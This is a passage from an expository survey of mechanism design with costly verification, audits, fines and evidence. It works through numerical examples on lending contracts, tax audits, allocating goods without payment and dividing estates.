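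The same virtual value applies to other sales. If buyers can choose how much to buy, the seller usually supplies too little to all but the highest-value buyers, and a more precise test reduces this distortion. In an auction, the seller should favour bidders whose values it can verify more precisely, other things equal.

### The right to walk away

These prices depend on the buyer's right to leave without owing anything after seeing the test result. The worst the seller can do to a liar is refuse the sale. A seller who could punish liars more heavily would not need such a precise test.

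Suppose the seller can take a deposit before the test and return it only to buyers who pass. The seller sets the price for each claim equal to the claimed value, so honest buyers gain nothing. A buyer who understates their value by s saves s if they pass, but loses the deposit if they fail. The lie does not pay if the deposit is at least

s/(e^(λs) − 1).

This is always less than 1/λ, so with λ = 2 a deposit of 0.5 deters every lie. The seller's average revenue rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the same as with a perfect test. Even with a precision of 0.01, which makes lies very hard to detect, a deposit of 100 would be enough, but that is a hundred times the most any buyer would pay for the item.

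In *Samurai Accountant*, Border and Sobel (1987) study payments of this kind, which an agent makes before an audit and may partly recover afterwards. Ball and Kattwinkel rule out such payments by giving the agent the right to walk away.

A deposit also relies on honest buyers always passing. If they failed by accident one time in twenty, a deposit of 0.5 would cost them 0.025 on average, and a deposit of 100 would cost them 5, far more than the item is worth. The seller could cover the average loss with a bonus for passing, but honest buyers would still have to risk 100 to buy something worth at most 1.

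## Audits and fines

A seller who takes a deposit can deter misreporting with a test that misses most lies. Fines similarly let a designer check only some reports when checks are accurate but too expensive to use every time. A tax authority, for example, can find out what almost anyone earned if it spends enough days on the case, but it cannot do this for everyone, so it has to decide which reports to audit and how heavily to fine the people it catches.

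### How often to check

Suppose that a lie would gain an agent G compared with honesty. The designer audits the report with probability p, and an audit always reveals the truth. A liar who gets caught loses the gain and pays a fine F. On average, lying then changes the agent's payoff by (1 − p) × G − p × F, so honesty is best if

p ≥ G/(G + F).

The table shows the lowest audit probability that deters a lie worth 100, and the average audit cost per report if each audit costs 20.

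| Fine | Audit probability | Audit cost per report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 300 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 900 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A larger fine deters lying with fewer audits, and it seems to have no downside because nobody lies and so nobody pays it. The largest possible fine therefore looks best.

### What limits the fine

An agent who owns 300 cannot pay a fine of 900, so the designer has to audit a quarter of the reports, however large a fine the law allows. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025) point out in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* that auditing after a good is handed out can weaken the punishment further, because the designer can no longer refuse the good to a liar, who has already benefited from it.

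Real fines vary widely relative to the gain from the violation. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives two examples. In Virginia, a driver who evades a toll owes the toll plus an administrative fee of up to $100. For a $5 toll, the full fee removes the expected gain if the state catches one evader in 21. China's export control authority fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their turnover from the illegal sale. An exporter who keeps the turnover but pays the fine gains nothing on average if the authority catches one sale in five at the lower rate, or one in ten at the higher.

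Wrongful findings are another reason to limit fines. Suppose that 5 percent of audits of honest agents wrongly find a lie. With a fine of 900, the designer needs to audit only slightly more often than before, about 10.5 percent of the time, but an honest agent now has about one chance in 190 of losing 900. With a fine of 9,900, the chance is about one in 1,900. The average loss is close to 5 in both cases, so the larger fine would matter little to an agent who cares only about averages but a great deal to one who dislikes risk.

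Risk aversion is a problem here only because honest people can be fined. If audits never made mistakes and nobody misreported by accident, only liars would risk a fine, and their risk aversion would make it more effective.

### Why debts have a fixed repayment

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, used the cost of checking to explain why many contracts ignore useful information. For example, a bond promises the same repayment however well the firm's project turns out, unless the firm goes bankrupt, and insurance policies often leave small losses uncovered. If the parties could see the facts for free, they could share risk better by making payments depend on them.

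In Townsend's basic model, one agent has a random income that the other cannot see. Before anyone knows the income, they agree on what the first agent will pay and on which incomes they will verify. The first agent then learns the income and either asks for verification, bearing its cost, or pays without it.

All unverified incomes must lead to the same payment, C. If the contract set different payments for two of them, the agent would always make the smaller payment. The agent will ask for verification only if the payment after verification, plus the cost of verifying, is less than C.

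Townsend proves that, in the optimal contract, the parties verify one party's income only when it is below some threshold. He shows this when the cost of verification depends on the size of the insurance payment, and when the cost is fixed and the other party is risk-neutral. Without verification, the payment is fixed. In a loan, this payment is the promised repayment, and verification is a bankruptcy. In insurance, it is the premium, and the policyholder files a claim only when the loss exceeds a deductible. The threshold depends on how expensive verification is. In one of his examples, verification uses up a fixed share of each insurance payment. As this share rises from zero to one, the optimal contract goes from full insurance to none.

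*Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts* (Gale and Hellwig, 1985) derives the standard debt contract in a model of lending. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and a borrower who cannot pay it goes through a costly bankruptcy in which the lender takes whatever the borrower has.

To see why debt reduces the need for checks, suppose a project returns 40, 80, 120 or 160 with equal probability. The lender must receive 70 on average, before the cost of any checks. The table compares a debt of 80 with a contract that gives the lender 70 percent of the return.

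| Return | Repayment under the debt | Check needed? | Repayment under the share | Check needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | yes | 28 | yes |
| 80 | 80 | no | 56 | yes |
| 120 | 80 | no | 84 | yes |
| 160 | 80 | no | 112 | no |

Both contracts bring the lender 70 on average. Under the share contract, the lender has to check every report except the highest, which no borrower would make falsely because it requires the largest payment. Under the debt contract, the lender checks only borrowers who report 40.

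Taking everything from a bankrupt borrower also reduces the number of checks. If the lender took only 20 from a borrower with 40, the other three repayments would have to rise to almost 87. A borrower with 80 could not pay that, so the lender would have to check that return too.

Gale and Hellwig find that a borrower never invests more than would be efficient if checks were free, and invests strictly less if there is any chance of a costly bankruptcy. Under some conditions, a borrower who starts with more wealth invests less in total than a poorer one.

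*Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* explains that the result of a check becomes public in Townsend's model, which can have many investors, but stays private in Gale and Hellwig's, which has one lender and one borrower. In either model, a lender who expects only honest borrowers to default may not want to pay for a check after a default, so the models' conclusions depend on the designer's commitment to checking.

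### Checking some claims at random

Townsend assumed in his main results that the parties either always verify a given income or never do. He then showed that they could do better by verifying at random, and called this a major criticism of his own scheme.

Suppose a project returns either 40 or 120, and the borrower owes 80. A borrower with 120 keeps 40 by repaying honestly. A borrower who falsely claims to have only 40 hands that over and keeps 80, but loses everything if the lender checks. The lender needs to check only half of the defaults, because the borrower then expects to keep 40 on average by lying, no more than by repaying. Townsend mentions bank examinations, companies' checks on their own divisions and tax audits as cases where the timing or choice of audits is partly random.

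He also notes that if an agent's utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, the threat of taking everything can deter lies at an audit probability as close to zero as the designer likes. There is no best probability, however, because nothing deters lying if the probability is zero.

Random checks are hard to combine with ordinary debt. In the example with four returns, a borrower whose return is 80 keeps nothing after repaying a debt of 80, and so would lie given any chance of not being caught. To check less often, the lender must leave this borrower something to lose and make up for it by collecting more from borrowers with higher returns, so the contract is no longer a simple debt.

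### Why honest agents may get money back

Border and Sobel study a risk-neutral principal who wants to extract money from a risk-neutral agent of unknown wealth. In an efficient scheme, agents who report more wealth pay more before any audit and are less likely to be audited, because agents are tempted to understate their wealth. Honest agents who are audited get part of their payment back.

An example shows how the refund helps. Suppose people have either 50 or 100, and the government wants to collect an average of 40 from the poor and 70 from the rich. A rich person who reports honestly keeps 30, and the government can take everything from a liar.

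If people who claim to be poor pay 40, a rich liar keeps 60 if not audited. The government must audit half of these claims to reduce the average payoff from lying to 30. Suppose instead that people who claim to be poor pay all 50 in advance and get 25 back if an audit confirms their claim. A rich liar now keeps only 50 if not audited, so auditing 40 percent of claims is enough (0.6 × 50 = 30). The poor still pay 40 on average, because 40 percent of them get the refund (50 − 0.4 × 25 = 40).

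The refund helps because only honest people receive it. The government can therefore charge more in advance without raising the average payment of the poor, and the higher charge leaves a successful liar with less. The poor face more risk, since most end up with nothing and the rest with 25, but the model treats them as indifferent to risk.

Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that such rewards are justified even when people are risk-averse. In very general circumstances, the designer should audit some reports at random and reward people whose reports turn out to be true.

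Rewarding agents whose reports pass an audit, and giving them slightly less when there is no audit, can deter lying while barely lowering an honest agent's utility. Suppose that utility is the square root of consumption, the audit rate is one quarter, and an honest agent with a low income consumes 36 whether or not an audit takes place. If the designer reduces consumption without an audit to 35 and raises it after a successful audit to 39, the average stays at 36 and the honest agent's average utility falls by about 0.002. An agent who has 28 more in income and lies consumes 63 instead of 64 when there is no audit. The liar never receives the reward, and so loses about 0.047 in average utility. The designer can use this extra deterrence to audit less often, and can spend part of the saving on compensating honest agents.

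### Audits compared with evidence

Audits and hard evidence both make reports depend on the truth, but they put different people in control.

| | Hard evidence | Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the check? | The agent, by presenting something | The designer, after receiving a report |
| Who bears the cost? | Nobody in the basic models, otherwise usually the agent | Usually the designer |
| Does silence matter? | Yes, but it may mean that the agent has nothing or is hiding something | Less, because the designer can look anyway |
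| Which lies does it block? | Claims that need proof the agent lacks | Any lie in an audited report, including a denial |

The last row matters most for taxes. A government that relied on people to prove their own income would have the same problem as the sponsor who could not tax finders of the rare coin. Receipts can support a deduction, but nobody would volunteer proof of extra earnings. An audit can expose those earnings because the taxpayer does not decide whether it happens.

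Townsend's basic model lies between the two. The agent with a low income asks for verification and bears its cost, so a default amounts to presenting expensive proof of low income. An agent who does not ask for verification has to pay in full.

Some audit rules are equivalent to an evidence structure. Suppose that the designer always audits certain claims and never audits the rest, and that a liar who gets caught ends up no better off than with honesty. Let N be the set of claims that the designer never audits. The only lies that can help an agent are those in N, so we can use Green and Laffont's model with

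M(t) = {t} together with N.

Audits work as if each type had a document that proved its own audited claim. The nested range condition always holds here. If type A can claim to be a different type B, then B is in N. Any other type that B can claim to be is also in N, so A can make that claim too. Truthful mechanisms are therefore enough. The designer chooses N, at a cost, but has to take an evidence structure as given.

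A list of what each type can present cannot describe random audits with limited fines, because whether an audit deters a lie depends on what the lie is worth, and this changes with the rule the designer chooses. An audit rate of 25 percent and a fine of 300 deter anyone who would gain up to 100 from a lie, but not someone who would gain 400. An authentication rate can describe these audits, since honest agents always pass and a liar passes with probability 1 − p, where p is the audit rate. If fines have no limit, a list is enough, because any positive audit rate can deter every lie.

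### Auditing many agents at once

The formula for one agent takes the audit probability as given. With many agents and a fixed number of auditors, this probability can depend on how many agents make the same claim, so if everyone lies, each liar may have a fairly low chance of being audited.

Das and colleagues study audits and fines for benefits and loans. In their model, the population is large enough that no individual affects the overall pattern of reports. There are m types, and agents who claim a higher type receive a higher payment. The designer chooses the probability of auditing each claim. Audits are accurate, and the penalty for a false claim depends only on the claim and is at least as large as both the payment and the cost of an audit. The designer never benefits when an agent falsely claims a higher type. If there are several equilibria, the designer assumes the worst one will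 occur.

Under these assumptions, a given false claim is worth the same to every agent who makes it, because the payment and the expected penalty do not depend on the agent's true type. Agents tell the truth if their honest payment exceeds the value of the best lie, and lie if it is lower. The designer therefore has to choose only this threshold and the claim that liars make.

In one example, half the agents should receive 1 and half should receive 2. An agent who falsely claims the higher payment pays a penalty of 4 if an audit exposes the lie, and each audit costs the designer 1. Lying is profitable if 2 − 4p is greater than 1, where p is the audit probability, so any probability above one quarter makes everyone honest. At exactly one quarter, agents are indifferent, and in the worst equilibrium they all claim the higher payment. The designer's payoff is then 0.25, compared with nearly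 1.875 at a slightly higher probability. No probability is optimal, because the designer can always improve on one above one quarter by moving slightly closer to one quarter.

Das and colleagues therefore look for policies that come as close to the optimum as the designer wants. Their algorithm takes a number of steps proportional to m², which is also how long it takes to read what each combination of true and reported type is worth to the designer. A designer who does not know how common each type is can still choose policies with a learning procedure, even if the shares change from round to round. Over T rounds with a population of size n, the procedure's total shortfall compared with the best fixed policy grows no faster than n × m × √(T log m), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

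The best policy may allow some lying. In a simulation with three types of agents, when most agents were of the highest type, the designer did better by letting everyone claim to be that type than by paying for enough audits to keep the others honest.

A designer might also wait to see the reports before choosing the audit probabilities. Das and colleagues prove that this brings no gain when audits have a constant cost and penalties do not rise proportionally faster than payments from one claim to the next. Waiting can help when the audit budget is fixed, because the designer can concentrate audits on high claims if suspiciously many are reported.

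Even then, the budget must be large enough. If everyone claims the highest type, a budget of B audits gives each agent an audit probability of at most B/n. Everyone lying is an equilibrium, whatever the policy, if

B/n ≤ (highest payment − second-highest payment)/(penalty for the highest claim).

In the example, this threshold is one quarter. If everyone were honest, only half the agents would claim the higher payment, and auditing slightly more than a quarter of those claims would take a budget of about n/8. A budget of n/5 is therefore more than enough to support honesty, but does not rule out the equilibrium in which everyone lies. Above the threshold, and with the same condition on penalties, the designer can guarantee the best result of any equilibrium within the budget.

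In this model, higher penalties can only help the designer. If the designer doubles every penalty and halves the audit probabilities, the agents' incentives stay the same and auditing costs less. This argument assumes that audits are accurate, so honest agents never pay a penalty. Das and colleagues leave noisy audits for future work.

### Giving people the grade they deserve

The designer in this model can choose to tolerate lies. Meir and colleagues instead require honesty to be best for every agent, whatever the others do, and allow the designer to be generous. In their example of a home exam, each student has a true score between 0 and 1 and wants the highest possible grade. An honest student may get more than the true score but never less. The largest permitted penalty is ξ, so no grade can be lower than −ξ. The teacher wants to retest few students and keep grades close to true scores.

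Their solution has a cutoff, γ. Students who report γ or less get γ without a retest. The teacher retests a student who reports a higher score t with probability

(t − γ)/(t + ξ).

A student who reported honestly gets t, and one who lied gets −ξ. In the deterrence formula, a student who would get γ by reporting honestly gains t − γ if a lie succeeds and loses γ + ξ if it fails. The table gives the retest probabilities for a cutoff of 0.5.

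| Reported score | No negative grades (ξ = 0) | Grades down to −1 (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 17% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% |

Meir and colleagues prove that no mechanism meeting their requirements can improve on this family. If γ is the most that a liar can expect from such a mechanism, honest students must get at least γ, or they would lie. Students with scores below γ must therefore get grades that are too high. A student who reports t and avoids a retest must get at least t, because the report may be honest. The retest probability for that report must be at least (t − γ)/(t + ξ), or a liar could expect more than γ.

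The cutoff determines how much accuracy the teacher gives up. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and grades cannot be negative, then with a cutoff of 0.5 the teacher retests about 15 percent of students and the average grade is 0.125 too high. A cutoff of 0.2 reduces that error to 0.02, but the teacher must retest 48 percent of students.

Real scores are often less spread out, which reduces the retesting needed. Using the distribution of scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, Meir and colleagues calculate that a teacher could keep the average bias below 5 percent of the grade by retesting 20 percent of students. They also apply the method to American incomes in 2013, treating the share of income that a taxpayer keeps as the grade. Nobody's correct share was below 0.6, so with a cutoff of 0.6 the government could tax everyone correctly by auditing 30 percent of people,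 provided it took the whole income of anyone it caught lying. A cutoff of 0.75, which caps the tax rate at 25 percent, would reduce the audits to 14.6 percent of people, with an average bias of 0.003.

The teacher does not need to know the distribution in advance. With n students, the teacher can set each student's cutoff using only the other students' reports, so no student can influence their own cutoff. The average bias then exceeds the target by at most 1/n, and the teacher does not have to retest more students than if the distribution were known.

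If the retest is noisy, honest students may do badly by chance, so the guarantee can hold only on average. One solution is to retest a student who reports t with probability t. The grade is t + 1/4 without a retest and 2s − 3/4 after a retest with score s. Honesty maximises the student's average grade, but the bias can reach 1/4 and grades can be negative. Meir and colleagues do not know whether their mechanisms for noisy retests are optimal.

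### Tax audits in Denmark

Fines for tax evasion are usually far too small for the formula to predict widespread honesty. Suppose that hiding some income saves 40 in tax, and that the fine is another 40. The tax authority would have to audit half of all taxpayers to deter this. Audits are much rarer than that, yet many people in rich countries pay most of what they owe.

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports a field experiment on tax audits in Denmark, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups, threatening an audit with a probability of either 100% or 50%.

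The audits found substantial tax evasion on self-reported income, such as earnings from self-employment, but almost none on income that third parties, such as employers and banks, also reported to the tax authority. Third parties report most Danish income, so overall evasion was modest. Evasion on self-reported income was probably higher than the audits found, because even a thorough audit can miss cash payments.

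Both an earlier audit and a letter threatening one led people to report more of the income that only they could report, but neither changed how much they reported of the income that third parties had already disclosed. Higher marginal tax rates increased evasion on self-reported income, but only slightly.

These results fit the deterrence formula if the chance of detection differs between kinds of income. A worker who understates a wage contradicts the employer's report, so the authority detects the lie almost every time and even a small fine is enough to deter it. For self-reported income, detection depends on an audit, and the letters made an audit seem more likely. Many Danish taxpayers appear to report their wages honestly because they have little chance of getting away with cheating. Third-party reporting also solves the problem of hidden evidence, because the taxpayer no longer controls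 the document that proves the income. This works only if the employer does not help the worker hide the income.

The experiment concerns individuals in a country with extensive third-party reporting, and audits may work differently elsewhere. *Government Audits* (2023) surveys studies that credibly measure the effects of audits on public spending. It finds benefits mostly in countries such as Brazil, where governments have a middling capacity to enforce rules. It argues this is because audits need both some abuse to uncover and a government able to detect and punish it. The paper also uses a spending threshold in American federal audit rules to compare cities that had to be audited with similar cities that did not, and finds no marginal effect on city finances.

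## Checking claims when fines are impossible or limited

A tax authority can fine the people it catches, but a government choosing a town for a new hospital usually can't fine the towns that lie. It could ask the towns to pay for the hospital, but that would defeat the purpose if the hospital is meant to serve the poor. Every town wants the hospital and knows more than the government about how much its people would use it. The government can send inspectors, but the worst it can do to a town that lied is build elsewhere.

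*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) finds the best rule for problems like this. Each agent has a value t, the designer's gain from giving that agent the good. Only the agent knows this value, and all agents want the good whatever their value. The designer knows how likely each value is, and can pay a cost c to check an agent and learn their value. The designer wants to maximise the average value of the agent who gets the good, minus the cost of checks.

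The designer could always check the agent who reports the highest value. Nobody would lie, because a liar who reported the highest value would lose the good. But the designer would have to pay for a check every time.

### The favoured agent

The optimal rule avoids some of these checks by favouring one agent. The designer chooses the favoured agent and a threshold v\* in advance, then compares the agents' net values (each agent's reported value minus the cost of checking it).

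- If all the other agents report net values below v\*, the favoured agent gets the good and the designer checks nobody.
- If any other agent reports a net value above v\*, the designer checks whoever has the highest net value, who may be the favoured agent. That agent gets the good if the report is true, and someone else gets it if not.

No agent gains by lying, even if it knows what the others have reported. When the other reports are all low, the favoured agent wins whatever it reports. In all other cases, an agent can win only by passing a check.

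To find the threshold, Ben-Porath and colleagues first define a value t\* by

E(t) = E(max{t, t\*}) − c,

where E denotes an average over the favoured agent's possible values, and then set v\* = t\* − c. The left side is what the designer gets by giving the good to the favoured agent unchecked. The right side is what the designer gets by comparing the favoured agent with a rival whose net value is exactly v\*, and checking the winner. At the threshold, the two are equally good.

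Suppose that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each check costs 0.08. The average value is 1/2. The larger of t and t\* equals t\* with probability t\*, and otherwise averages (1 + t\*)/2, so its overall average is (1 + t\*²)/2. The equation becomes

1/2 = (1 + t\*²)/2 − 0.08,

which gives t\* = 0.40 and v\* = 0.32. A rival therefore has to report more than 0.40 to make the designer check anyone.

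Let town A be the favoured agent and B and C its rivals. If A, B and C report 0.15, 0.35 and 0.25, neither rival's report reaches 0.40, so A gets the hospital without a check, even though B would use it more. If they report 0.55, 0.70 and 0.45, the government checks B, confirms the report and builds the hospital there, for a gain of 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62.

A better rival can even make the government worse off. If A's value is 0.80 and both rivals' values are below 0.40, the government gains 0.80. If B's value then rises to 0.45, A still wins, but the government has to check A first and gains only 0.72.

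### Why favouring one agent is optimal

With two agents, suppose the designer checks someone only when the rival reports more than a. The designer's average gain is then

2/3 − a³/6 − 0.08 × (1 − a).

The higher value averages 2/3. The next term is the loss from sometimes passing over a better rival, and the last is the average cost of checks.

| Rule | a | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Always check the highest report | 0 | 0.587 |
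| Check only if the rival reports more than the cost of a check | 0.08 | 0.593 |
| Optimal favoured-agent rule | 0.40 | 0.608 |
| Never check | 1 | 0.500 |

Favouring one agent helps because that agent needs no check when its rivals report low values. It would win whatever it reported, so it has nothing to gain by exaggerating.

Ben-Porath and colleagues show that no more complicated rule does better. Their proof uses the fact that a given false claim brings the same chance of winning whatever the liar's true value, so the designer only has to deter the type with the lowest honest chance of winning. If φ is this lowest chance and p(t) is the chance of winning with a report of t, the designer must check and award the good with probability at least p(t) − φ, because a liar wins only if the designer does not check. A higher φ reduces checking but forces the designer to give the good to low-value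 agents more often. For a given threshold, the designer's gain is linear in the agents' guaranteed chances, so the designer does best by concentrating the guarantee on a single agent. Every optimal mechanism is in effect a favoured-agent rule or a lottery over equally good ones.

The designer should favour the agent with the highest t\* − c. In the example, an agent who costs 0.18 to check has a t\* of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.42, so the designer should favour this agent over those who cost 0.08 to check. This gives agents a reason to make themselves hard to check. Agents whose values are higher on average or more predictable are also better candidates. Being favoured never hurts an agent, but a favoured agent may still rarely get the good. In one of the paper's examples, the favoured agent gets it slightly more than 1 percent of the time, because the rival's value is nearly always above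 the threshold.

### When the truth comes out after the award

A university may pay out part of a scholarship before discovering that the student exaggerated. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies this problem with applicants who look identical to the designer. The designer can check the winner for free, but can take back only a share c of what the prize is worth to the winner.

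Suppose this share is three-quarters and the highest claim wins. An applicant with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly, so they do better to claim the maximum and keep a quarter of the prize if they win. Once these applicants exaggerate, those with somewhat higher values have to do the same, and eventually everyone claims the maximum, which leaves the designer no better off than drawing lots.

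To prevent this, the designer must ensure that

lowest chance of winning ≥ (1 − c) × highest chance of winning.

Here, the worst applicant's chance of being chosen must be at least a quarter of the best applicant's. The designer therefore has to give weak applicants some chance and limit the strongest applicants' advantage.

With few applicants, the designer lets them claim any value within a restricted range and chooses the applicant with the highest claim, breaking ties at random. If there are two applicants and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the range runs from 4/9 to 7/9. Applicants whose value is below the range claim 4/9, and those whose value is above it claim 7/9. The designer penalises a winner who overstated their value, unless they claimed the minimum of 4/9.

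With more applicants, the range shrinks to a single bar, z. The designer shortlists everyone who claims to be above the bar and a random fraction of the others, then draws the winner from the shortlist. If the shortlist is empty, the designer draws from all the applicants. The best bar balances the distortions above and below it. In the example, this requires (1/4) × z²/2 = (1 − z)²/2, so z = 2/3.

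| Applicants | Optimal rule | Best applicant's chance | Worst applicant's chance | Average value of winner | Average if values were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Claims from 4/9 to 7/9 | 8/9 | 2/9 | 0.650 | 0.667 |
| 3 | Shortlist everyone above 2/3 and 7% of the rest | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 10 | Shortlist everyone above 2/3 and 25% of the rest | 1/5 | 1/20 | 0.667 | 0.909 |

Applicants beyond the third bring no benefit. They make it more likely that somebody is excellent, but they also reduce a weak applicant's chance of winning, so the designer has to reduce the strongest applicant's chance in proportion. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point to anecdotes about personnel departments that throw away a random pile of applications, which can be part of an optimal rule in their model.

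### Costly checks and weak penalties

Li combines the two problems in *Mechanism Design with Costly Verification and Limited Punishments* (2017; journal version 2020). Checks cost money, and a liar who is caught keeps part of the prize. The optimal rule has a lower and an upper threshold. If all claims are below the lower threshold, the designer picks an applicant at random and checks nobody. If the highest claim is between the thresholds, the designer picks the applicant who made it and checks them with some probability. If any claims are above the upper threshold, the designer picks one of those applicants at random and always checks the winner.

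Suppose again that values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a check costs 0.08, but that the designer can take back only 90 percent of the prize. Li's formulas give the following thresholds.

| Applicants | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | none |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 6 or more | 0.79 | 0.79 |

With two applicants, the rule resembles that of Ben-Porath and colleagues but treats both applicants alike. With six or more, the thresholds meet and the designer can use a shortlist. The rule would never have an upper threshold if the designer could take back the whole prize, but it would always have one if checks were free.

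Weaker penalties have two opposing effects on the upper threshold. They make exaggeration harder to deter, which is a reason to treat more of the top applicants alike. But the designer must also check more often, which is a reason to save on checks by raising the lower threshold. Raising it improves the weakest applicants' chances, so they have less reason to lie.

Li also finds that the number of applicants can change which group the designer should favour. Suppose two groups have the same average value, but values in one group vary more. With few applicants, the designer should favour the group whose values vary less, as in Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, but with enough applicants, the designer should favour the other group because it contains more people with very high values.

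### When applicants bring the proof

A designer who relies on evidence from the agents instead of checks has to make hiding it unattractive.

In *Project selection with partially verifiable information*, Goel and Hann-Caruthers (2020) consider a firm that must choose one of several projects. An agent knows how profitable each project is but has their own favourites. The agent can understate a project's profit by withholding evidence but cannot overstate it. In one example, a hiring committee that prefers sociable programmers can hide a candidate's coding certificates but cannot forge them.

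The nested range condition holds here, so the firm can limit itself to truthful mechanisms. Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that these are exactly the mechanisms in which the firm puts some projects "on the table" and lets the agent choose among them. One project is always on the table, and higher reported profits can add projects but never remove any. Understating a profit can therefore only reduce the agent's options.

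With two projects, the best rule is to make one always available and the other available only if its proven profit meets a cutoff. If the agent's preferences are unrelated to profit, the cutoff is the average profit. When profits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the firm earns 0.5625 on average, compared with 0.5 if the agent had no evidence. The gain is modest because the firm has to let the agent choose among the available projects, even when the evidence shows that the agent's favourite is less profitable. If the profits and the agent's payoffs are normally distributed, the cutoff falls as the agent's interests become more aligned with the firm's. For more than two projects, Goel and Hann-Caruthers conjecture that cutoffs are still optimal but do not prove it.

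With several applicants, the designer also has to decide what each document proves. *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation* (Huang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a housing authority that wants to favour disabled applicants who have no disqualifying tenancy record. One document proves disability and another proves a clean record. If the authority can read only one document per claim, it cannot verify both facts. Requiring applicants to submit everything does not help, because the authority cannot tell whether they have.

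A claim is certifiable if everyone entitled to make it has evidence that nobody else can present. For example, an applicant's claim to be disabled and have a clean record is certifiable if such applicants can submit documents proving both together.

Huang and Lee show that the proof applicants need also depends on how the authority organises priority. A points system places everyone on one scale, so applicants need to prove only that they belong at or above each cutoff. A reserve sets aside homes for a group, so applicants must prove that they belong to it. When a points system requires more than the evidence can prove, the authority can treat each document as if it came from the lowest-priority person able to present it. Disabled applicants with a clean record who show only the disability document then rank no higher than other disabled applicants.

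Even with better evidence, the two systems are not interchangeable. Suppose some homes are reserved for disabled people with a clean record and others for homeless people with a clean record. Neither group contains the other, so no single ranking can reproduce both reserves.

### Dividing an estate

Sometimes the designer can divide the good. For example, when a company fails or someone dies in debt, the estate may be too small to pay every claim in full. The constrained equal awards rule pays every claimant the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. The more familiar proportional rule pays everyone the same fraction of their claim.

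In *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* (November 2026), Ertemel asks which rule for dividing an estate needs the fewest audits to keep claimants honest. Every claimant has a certified claim of L, and some are entitled to a larger total, H. The estate can cover L for everyone but not H for everyone. An audit always reveals the truth, and a claimant caught exaggerating has the claim reduced to L and pays a fixed fine. Ertemel compares rules that treat equal claims equally, never pay anyone more than they claim, and leave no money unused while claims remain unpaid.

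Suppose three claimants share an estate of 5, L is 1, H is 3 and the fine is 1. If all three claim 3, both rules pay each of them 5/3. A claimant who instead claimed 1 would get 1 under constrained equal awards, so exaggerating gains 0.67. Under the proportional rule, that claimant would get only 5/7, so exaggerating gains 0.95. Constrained equal awards needs 1.2 audits on average, and the proportional rule needs at least 1.46.

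Ertemel proves that constrained equal awards is the only rule that minimizes the expected number of audits for every combination of claims. It pays modest claims in full, which is the most any permitted rule can pay, so claimants have the least to gain from exaggerating. The same rule is best whatever the size of the fine.

The authority also has to coordinate its audits. Suppose that two claimants share an estate of 4, with L, H and the fine as before, and both claim 3 when they are entitled to only 1. If the authority audits each independently with probability one half, it sometimes catches only one of them, and the other gets 3 instead of 2. Each claimant gets 1.25 on average by lying, more than the honest payoff of 1. If the authority flips one coin to decide whether to audit both or neither, each gets only 1 on average by lying. Ertemel notes that other rules may do better when there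 are more than two possible claims or when audits make mistakes.

The result also depends on who pays for the proof. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, November 2026) assumes that claimants pay for the proof behind each dollar they claim, and pay at least as much for a false dollar as for a true one. Under that assumption, constrained equal awards cannot guarantee honesty if proving a true claim costs anything, because someone who already receives the common maximum gains nothing by proving the rest of their claim.

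With two claimants, the best alternative is the contested garment rule from the Talmud. It first gives each claimant whatever part of the estate the other does not claim, then splits the rest equally. If the estate is 100 and the claims are 60 and 80, the claimants get 40 and 60. Each extra dollar claimed, up to the size of the estate, brings the claimant 50 cents. Claimants are therefore honest if a true dollar costs at most 50 cents to claim and a false one costs at least 50 cents. Zumer and colleagues show that no rule in a broad class keeps claimants honest over a wider range of costs, and extend the result to more than two claimants.

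### Allocating goods repeatedly

A designer who cannot take a good back may still be able to punish a liar later. Dai and colleagues study a planner who allocates one item per round among the same K agents without knowing how their values are distributed. The planner can audit the winner after each round but can punish lies only through future allocations.

The strength of this threat depends on how often an agent would win in future if everyone were honest. The planner has to estimate this from past reports, which agents may have distorted to influence the estimate. Dai and colleagues therefore let agents flag estimates that look wrong, and prove that doing so is in the agents' interest. Their mechanism also adjusts the audit rate as the planner learns. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with always choosing the highest-value agent is at most proportional to K², however large T is. The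 expected number of audits grows no faster than K³ log T, so the planner audits a shrinking share of the rounds.

In public housing, both homes and applicants arrive over time. Chen and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design without Monetary Transfers*, find the best rule when the designer pays for checks and for keeping applicants or homes waiting. An applicant joins the queue only if their reported value is above a cutoff that depends on the state of the queue. When the queue is full, a newcomer who reports a high enough value replaces the person who reported the lowest. Each new home goes to the person in the queue with the highest reported value. The designer checks that person only then, since an earlier check would be wasted if someone else later took their place. If homes are waiting instead of applicants, the cutoff falls as the number of waiting homes grows.

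Chen and Li consider only rules that never hold back a good while people are waiting. Holding one back for a better applicant could sometimes be more efficient, but they note that legal or ethical constraints often make this infeasible for homes and kidneys.

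## Whether the designer must commit in advance

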